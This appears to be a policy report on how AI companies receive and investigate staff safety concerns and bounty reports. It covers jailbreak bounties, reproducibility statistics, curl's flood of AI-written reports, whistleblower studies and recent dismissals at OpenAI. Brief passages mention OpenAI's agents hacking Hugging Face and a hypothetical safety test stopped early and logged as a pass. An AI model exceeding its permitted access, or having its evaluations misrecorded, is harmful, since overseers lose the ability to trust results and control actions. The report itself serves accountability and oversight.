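| Summary | Somebody stopped a test early and recorded it as a pass |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank |
| Web address or location | Blank |
| Demonstration, such as a script or screenshot | Blank |
| Possible effects, if applicable | Blank |
| Recommended fix | "Somebody should look into this" |

Five of the eight fields stay blank, whereas California's form for critical safety incidents collects only four facts. Some of the blanks don't matter much. Nobody can give steps to reproduce a decision that a colleague made last month, and the intake team can work out the possible effects once it knows which test was involved. For a report about conduct, it would be better to ask "where might there be a record of this?" than "how can we reproduce it?", and "how do you know?" than to ask for a demonstration.

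The sharing part of the proposal is further from current practice. Anthropic asks a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately, and promises never to restrict such reports. But participants in its model safety bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement that stops them from revealing any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. Read literally, this would stop a participant from warning a competitor whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic could fix this by allowing confidential reports to other affected developers.

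### Why model flaws are hard to reproduce

Flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce than conventional software bugs, which usually reappear if somebody repeats the same steps on the same version. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording sometimes isn't enough to reproduce the problem. Closely related models can answer the same question differently, and a flaw can vanish and return as Google adjusts a model. Even when nothing has changed, the same input may not reliably produce the same answer.

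Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. A triage team that tries the prompt 20 times has a 33% chance of seeing that answer, and would need 149 tries for a 95% chance. If the team initially thought the report was equally likely to be true or false, 20 harmless answers should lower its estimate that the report is true only to 40%, while 149 would lower it to about 5%. A team that closes the case as "could not reproduce" after a few tries has very little evidence that the report is false.

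This flaw would also fail OpenAI's test for hijacked agents, which requires an attack to work at least half the time. That threshold saves effort because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But if people sent the prompt a million times, a flaw that appears 2% of the time would produce 20,000 dangerous answers. A company can reasonably use the threshold to decide who gets paid, but it is less suited to deciding which dangers to investigate.

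In reports about model behaviour, the prompt and the earlier conversation are often the most useful facts, and a missing model name or version can matter less when the report includes them. If the reporter supplies the exact prompt but doesn't know which of five versions answered it, a script can try the prompt 149 times on each, or 745 times in all. A team that knows the version but has only the description "it helped with something dangerous" doesn't know what to type. The date and the product can also be enough to identify the version if the company records which versions were running at what times.

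A report can describe a real problem even if it names the wrong company. Many businesses build products on another company's model, and their users may not know whose. Jailbreaks can also work on several developers' systems, so an AI company that receives a prompt that worked on a competitor's model should try it on its own. If the prompt fails, the report may still be true of the competitor's model.

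The allegation about the stopped test is different because it concerns a past event. Running the test again could reveal whether the model is dangerous, but a clean result wouldn't show that the original test was recorded honestly. To check that, the team needs the log, and to find the log it needs to know the model, the test or the date.

### What happens to reports that a team cannot confirm

Under the May 2026 rules for its security bounty, Anthropic won't pay for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue. If several people report the same flaw, it pays only the first whose report it can fully reproduce. The second rule makes sense when the first report has already proved the flaw. But when the first report is unproven, a second person's independent report of the same thing may justify a search, so an intake team shouldn't dismiss it as a duplicate.

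The best public figures come from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder Daniel Stenberg and six other long-time maintainers handled the security reports. Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, gives the results for the first 477 reports, which arrived over about five and a half years from April 2019:

| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed security flaw | 73 | 15% |
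| Real bug, but no security problem | 92 | 19% |
| Neither | 311 | 65% |
| Still under assessment | 1 | Less than 1% |

The second row is a useful warning for intake teams, because these people had found something that needed fixing even though they were wrong to call it a security flaw. Google's rate looks lower still, since its *About This Section* says about 90% of submissions have little or no practical security significance. Neither set of figures shows how many reports failed because nobody could reproduce them, so an AI company can't use them to estimate how often an unreproducible report is true.

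At first, the curl team usually dismissed the worst reports in a few minutes. Its median time to confirm that a report described a real security problem was 36 hours. Long, plausible reports that turned out to be wrong took much more work. HackerOne lowers a person's reputation score when a team closes their report as "not applicable", so some reporters argued for a milder label. A company shouldn't keep any such score for its staff, because an employee who expects a mistaken report to count against them will probably wait until they are certain before raising a concern.

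### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2025 many more of the reports curl received were long, plausible and wrong. About 20% of submissions in the first half of the year were "AI slop", written by a language model with little human checking. The share of all reports that described real flaws fell below 5%. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so the team put in at least 30 hours of work per confirmed flaw.

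Some of these reports came from beginners hoping for money. In Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, said that AI agents had also misled experienced researchers. Other people had built systems that scanned for flaws and submitted reports automatically.

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. According to LWN, he added a question about AI use to the form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws.

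The number of reports fell substantially at first. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so the end of the payments may not have been the only cause. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and the number of reports rose again. Stenberg's *The pressure* describes more than one report a day, about double the 2025 rate, and says the quality was much higher. Researchers were using better AI tools and checking the results. Halfway through one release cycle, the team already had a record twelve confirmed flaws to fix. Even good reports often described ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports and one confirmed flaw in one April week.

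Demanding proof doesn't solve this second problem, because the reports already include it. In July 2026, the curl team accepted security reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Since 26 October, according to Stenberg in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the project has asked people to report minor flaws publicly, so that others can help assess them, and to keep only the serious ones private. A large AI developer in California couldn't close its staff channel for a month, because the law requires it to run one and to send monthly updates, so it would need more people or a stricter order of priority.

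Large companies have also restricted their bounties. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on 1 October 2026. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and the vast majority were invalid. Google promised an update in early 2027. Intel also suspended a bounty, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that Intel hasn't confirmed AI-written reports were the reason.

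eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* describes how Apple limits the number of reports each researcher can have open and imposes 180-day pauses on people who repeatedly send AI findings they haven't checked. The cap affected at least one report of a valid Mac flaw. A per-person cap is easy to administer, but it doesn't account for how serious the next report might be.

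### Whether staff should have to meet the same requirements

Bounty programmes can require a demonstration because the reporter can usually produce one. Someone who finds a way to hijack an AI agent, for example, can record the attack. But an employee who saw a test stop early may have no access to the log, and copying it could break security rules or expose the employee. If the company required proof from staff, it would mostly hear about problems they could document safely. It could miss falsified records, because a person who falsifies a record has a strong reason to make the falsification hard to document.

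Staff are also much less likely to send such a flood of reports. Anyone can submit bounty reports, using a new name each time, and may get paid for them. An AI company has a limited number of employees, who normally earn nothing by reporting and may put their careers at risk. The median NAVEX customer substantiated 44% of reports, compared with curl's 5% or less in 2025. These figures measure different things, but they don't justify treating staff reports with the same suspicion as bounty reports.

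The reports that exhausted curl's team were long and detailed. A two-sentence message takes a minute to read and an hour to follow up with a question. Requiring a minimum level of detail would therefore save an intake team little time, and it might encourage staff to have a language model pad their reports. Some employees will use one anyway, perhaps to disguise their writing style, which is a good reason not to ban it. On the form, the team can ask them to check the text for anything the model added and to mark what they saw themselves.

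Some of Stenberg's advice to security researchers would also suit staff. He asks them to begin with a few plain sentences, in their own words, explaining what is wrong and what harm it could do. He also asks them to give the version and stay available for questions. An AI company could ask staff for all of this and accept "I don't know" as an answer. It should be more careful about letting staff decide how serious their own reports are. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a flaw, but some AI insiders told AIWI that they feared turning a minor issue into a crisis.

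Unlike most outsiders, staff can also check the company's records. An employee who already uses the test logs at work could look up the run number in a minute and save the team forty days of searching. But many systems record who opens a file, and if only one person looks at that run in the week before a report arrives, the anonymous line won't protect them. The team should ask what the reporter has already seen before asking them to look for anything new. If a further check would be unusual for someone in that job, the team should do it itself, preferably as part of a routine audit of many runs.

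## Surveys and cases from AI companies on whether staff keep using the channels

AI companies don't publish how many staff use their reporting channels, or how many come back after a first report. Outsiders have to rely on interviews with insiders, a few surveys, and cases that became public. These suggest that many insiders don't know about the channels or don't trust them, but they can't show how common either problem is.

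### Interviews and surveys

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. A large share didn't know about their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap that would make their working lives harder. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal reporting. A company could fix that by training everyone, so that attending reveals nothing.

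AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews or an exact share. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower nonprofit probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could produce better figures. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what stops people from speaking up, how they evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for raising them. To screen out impostors, AIWI also includes questions about trivial details that only insiders would know. AIWI plans to publish a report, but there appear to be no results yet. The survey is for employees, so it may miss the contractors' staff who run some of the safety tests. AIWI also won't compare companies, so the results may not show any one company how well its own channel is working.

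The survey page also shows how hard it is to promise anonymity precisely. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but also says it spots fake answers by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean that it monitors only the timing of answers, but a cautious engineer would notice the contradiction. An intake team should tell staff exactly what its system records.

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Fear of an industry blacklist was a reason for 42%, and fear of losing equity was a reason for 40%.

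This is weak evidence. It isn't clear how the agency found its respondents, how many there were, or whether they worked for companies that develop frontier models. Someone who let an exaggerated claim about a product pass would count towards the 82%. The question was also about meetings, where everyone can see who is speaking, so the answers may not apply to an anonymous form. The worry about equity is at least plausible, since many AI staff hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares.

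### Fear and the belief that nothing will happen

The agency's question covered only people who stayed quiet because of the risk. Researchers who study silence at work call this defensive silence and distinguish it from acquiescent silence, where people say nothing because they don't expect speaking up to change anything. Anonymity can reduce fear, but it does little for someone who expects the company to ignore the report. A company that assumes all silence comes from fear could therefore build an excellent anonymous line and still receive few reports.

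People with vague concerns seem especially likely to expect nothing to come of a report. Someone who saw a safety test stop early but doesn't know which model it was for can guess that the intake team will struggle with the report. OpenAI has already warned its staff in its policy that it might not investigate.

Beri and Baker looked for both kinds of discouragement in 30 whistleblower cases. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, press reports and academic work. The table shows how many cases they found each discouraging factor in.

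| Discouraging factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |

Where the evidence was clear, fear of retaliation was present in 72% of cases and doubt that anyone would act in 71%, so companies have as much reason to worry about doubt as about fear. But everyone in the sample reported anyway. People who were certain that nobody would act probably wouldn't be in the sample, so the table may understate how often doubt keeps people silent.

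### From internal reports to outside ones

Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to somebody outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal. Between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers. (The ranges allow for cases where the evidence was unclear.)

Beri and Baker's cases don't establish that internal channels usually fail, because cases tend to become famous when somebody goes outside. A problem that a manager fixed the next morning wouldn't be on Wikipedia's list. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias, but point out that other research without it also finds whistleblowers moving towards outside channels. Their sample is also unusual in that only 13% sought anonymity, compared with 55% of reports at the median NAVEX customer.

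At least 90% of the whistleblowers also knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, so few of them had vague concerns. Someone who knows only part of what happened has less to offer a journalist or a regulator. If the company closes their report without a reply, they may give up, and the company would not learn what it had missed.

Evidence from the AI industry has the same bias. AIWI chose 22 cases from more than 70 that it reviewed at AI and large technology companies. In all six cases with a named whistleblower, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company. In the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI concludes that in each of those 16 cases the internal channel didn't cover the concern, was inadequate, or was itself part of the problem, but it relied on public sources, which rarely show what anonymous insiders tried first. AIWI also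 cites SEC figures showing that three-quarters of the people who received awards in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. So companies often get a chance to deal with a concern before it goes outside the company, but how often they do so is unknown because successful internal reports seldom become public.

None of these sources measures how many people stop reporting after a closure without an explanation. The earlier calculation used an assumed rate of one deterred report per ten such closures. The exact rate matters little when deciding whether to write an explanation, because in that example a later report was worth 132 hours and an explanation took half an hour. Explaining is therefore worthwhile if it prevents even one lost report per 264 closures.

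### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). The signatories argued that AI poses serious risks and that insiders are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They didn't describe a particular incident, model or date, so no intake team could have investigated the letter as a safety report.

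That makes the letter easy to criticise, but it was mainly a request for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with the right expertise. The signatories also had reasons to avoid details. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when leaving OpenAI. According to AIWI, this put about $2 million of equity at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth.

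No one formally judged the letter, but OpenAI replied to it in the press. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who was proud of the company's safety record and agreed that rigorous debate is crucial. The company also pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. The reply showed that a channel existed, but it didn't address the request for a route outside the company or whether staff trusted the existing channel.

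OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns four months later, after a separate dispute over its non-disclosure agreements. AIWI believes Kokotajlo's case helped bring about later laws such as SB 53, but says the direct link is unknown.

A letter like this is poor evidence about any particular AI system, but fairly good evidence that several people don't trust the existing channel. An intake team that received one could offer each signatory a private conversation and ask whether a specific event prompted them to sign, since some would probably have one in mind.

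### Staff who wanted OpenAI to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had spent several days describing gun violence. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted the company to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so. OpenAI's leaders decided not to tell them, and the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. Police identified the user as the suspect.

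These employees reviewed such messages as part of their work rather than reporting through a hotline, but their concern resembles many forecasts about AI systems. They had the account and the user's exact words, but apparently no date, place or target. A company spokeswoman said a report to the police would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A forecast without a date will nearly always fail a test of imminence, even if the harm is fairly likely. The rule that weighs probability and harm against the burden of responding would not automatically exclude it.

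Police had visited the suspect's home several times over mental health concerns, and firearms were once temporarily removed from it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI knew this. A referral would have let the police combine this history with what OpenAI knew, although nobody can say what they would have done with it. Similarly, a report that looks too thin to one department of a company may make sense to another.

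Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a meeting that summer where staff reviewed about ten cases to agree on criteria. The investigations team wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 the company was making each year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI's position was that an unannounced police visit can cause real distress to a young person and their family.

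OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It didn't report a teenager in Texas who role-played an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since. Neither his case nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting is enough to show whether OpenAI's reporting threshold was right. Somebody would have to follow up many cases on both sides of it.

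Who overruled the staff is in dispute. Bond (2026) reports allegations that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Outsiders can't see what the employees wrote or what reasons they were given because the internal record isn't public, though the lawsuits may eventually make some of it public.

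OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised after the shooting, and the company says it has strengthened its procedures and would refer the same account to the police today. It isn't known whether the employees who lost the argument became less willing to raise similar cases. When leaders reject a forecast, they could write down which new fact would change their minds. Staff would then know what to look for and have a reason to raise the concern again.

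### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new model designs, which could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand and control. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July.

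Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's reporting, reports that OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

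Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, that they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. They deny being the source of a press leak about the new designs.

Each also described the reasons they had heard. According to the US public broadcaster NPR, Korbak said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

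OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers for speaking up. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company says the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter covers, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once. It said it agreed, however, with their recommendations on outside assessors and on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored.

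The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether this was retaliation. OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations doesn't settle this, because someone can be right about a safety problem and still break a confidentiality rule while pursuing it.

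Even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, the dismissals could discourage reports. The three dismissed employees wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang said that staff who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why". This is their impression, and no survey has tested it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah treat the dismissals as evidence that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. All three support whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral. Twenty House Democrats responded to the case by asking Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

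The dismissals may also make reports vaguer, since staff who are unsure what they are allowed to share tend to leave details out. In this case, anyone checking the concern would need to know the model's design, which was a company secret.

Anthropic has set clearer rules for sharing information with one outside group, METR. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. OpenAI said it had run a pilot that placed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could share. The list of exceptions should be much shorter for a company's own intake team, and ideally empty.

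### Prompt replies and reasons for closure

There seems to be no study of whether a prompt reply makes AI staff more likely to report again. The case for replying promptly rests on indirect evidence, such as the doubts that Beri and Baker found and the faster answers that software projects got when they asked questions quickly. But a reply takes only a few minutes, so it doesn't need strong evidence to justify it. It should include who will read the report and when the reporter will next hear back.

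A reason for closure takes more thought. Suppose the team has asked the author of the report about the stopped test for details, received no answer, and searched the logs with a script. It could write:

> We looked through the test logs for both upcoming models and found no run that ended before its planned time. The search would miss a run if somebody had changed the plan afterwards. We have kept your report on file. If you can tell us the month or whether a contractor ran the test, we will look again.

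The reporter learns what the team checked, what it could have missed, and which fact would reopen the case. There is a small risk that the reader is the person who falsified the record, trying to find out what the company knows. If the team suspects this, it can leave out how it searched.

OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to explain a dismissal to the public, but a weaker one for not giving the dismissed employee a written explanation. Without one, the employee can't correct a mistake, and colleagues are left with rumours. The same is true when a company closes a safety report without giving the person who raised it a written explanation.

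### Routes around managers and protection from retaliation

A reporting route that only goes one level up may not be enough. In one of AIWI's cases, Google researcher Timnit Gebru had her manager's approval for a paper on the risks of AI, but executives blocked its publication. She would have needed a route past the executives. At OpenAI, the dismissed researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI found that the company's policy gives staff who object to an outcome no direct route to that committee.

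Most policies rely on the reporter to avoid a recipient with a conflict of interest, but someone with a vague concern may not know who was involved. Sending every report to two people who answer to different executives would be safer. Either one should be able to open an inquiry, but both should have to agree to close a report.

The evidence on retaliation is stronger than the evidence on any other measure here. More than half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered it, and in the survey of garment workers in Bangladesh, people reported far more harassment when their answers couldn't be traced to them. But a ban on retaliation mainly deters the obvious kinds. One insider told AIWI that they expected subtle and indirect consequences from using the official channel, not dismissal. Legal protection can also come too late. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won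 two court cases and about £10,000, but AIWI says he is still out of work.

A company can look for subtle retaliation by comparing a reporter's pay rises, ratings and projects with those of colleagues in similar jobs six and twelve months after a named report. Somebody outside the reporter's line of management could do this. A handful of reporters a year would be too few to prove anything statistically, but the comparison could reveal that one person lost every good project after speaking up. It wouldn't work for anonymous reporters, whose protection depends on the company not finding out who they are.

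A company will sometimes have a genuine reason to discipline an employee who has raised concerns. It can't promise that filing a safety report protects people from the consequences of leaking secrets, because some would then file one just for that protection. It can still promise that someone independent of the managers the employee criticised will review the evidence before any discipline, and that the employee will receive the reasons in writing.

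### Published counts

AIWI wants AI companies to publish the number of reports they receive, the outcomes, the complaints of retaliation, and how satisfied reporters were. It also suggests publishing the share of reporters who later left the company. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their cases, mostly in their annual reports.

AIWI doesn't offer evidence that publishing counts leads to more reports. Publishing them could plausibly counter staff's belief that nothing will happen if they report, but only if the figures show that reports led to changes, not just how many were made.

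The companies have responded coolly to calls for openness. An unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, and Meta and Alphabet didn't answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. Publishing small counts can expose the person who made a report, but a company could publish firm-wide ranges, such as "20 to 30 reports", with no breakdown by department. Once enough time had passed to disguise the source, it could also tell staff what individual reports had led to, such as repeating two safety tests.

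### Advice before reporting

Some staff need help deciding whether they have anything to report. AIWI set up a service for them called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without sharing confidential information. The employee who saw the test stop could ask when it is normal to record an unfinished test as a pass. An expert might reply that some test plans allow it once the result is clear, and suggest checking whether this plan does. The employee might then drop the concern or send the intake team a much more precise report.

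There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used the service or what came of it. An outside expert who can't see the test plan can't say whether somebody broke it. If the model's release is two weeks away, waiting for an expert could also make the report too late to be useful. An employee in that position should report first and ask for advice while the intake team is working.

AIWI also urges insiders to see a lawyer before raising a concern, even internally, because their protection depends on what they have signed and whom they have already told. At least three of its six named whistleblowers had legal support. Beri and Baker recommend that any government office for AI whistleblowers advise people on whether they have reasonable grounds to believe somebody broke the rules. They add that whistleblowers are often under severe strain, citing a study of 26 people in the pharmaceutical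 industry, half of whom reported health problems related to stress. Someone under that strain may well leave out an important fact that an adviser would have asked about.

After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff may worry that talking to any outsider about a safety concern could get them fired. A company can reduce that worry by naming an independent lawyer and a technical adviser whom staff may consult, and listing what staff may tell each one. It should pay both a fixed annual fee, so that no invoice shows who called.
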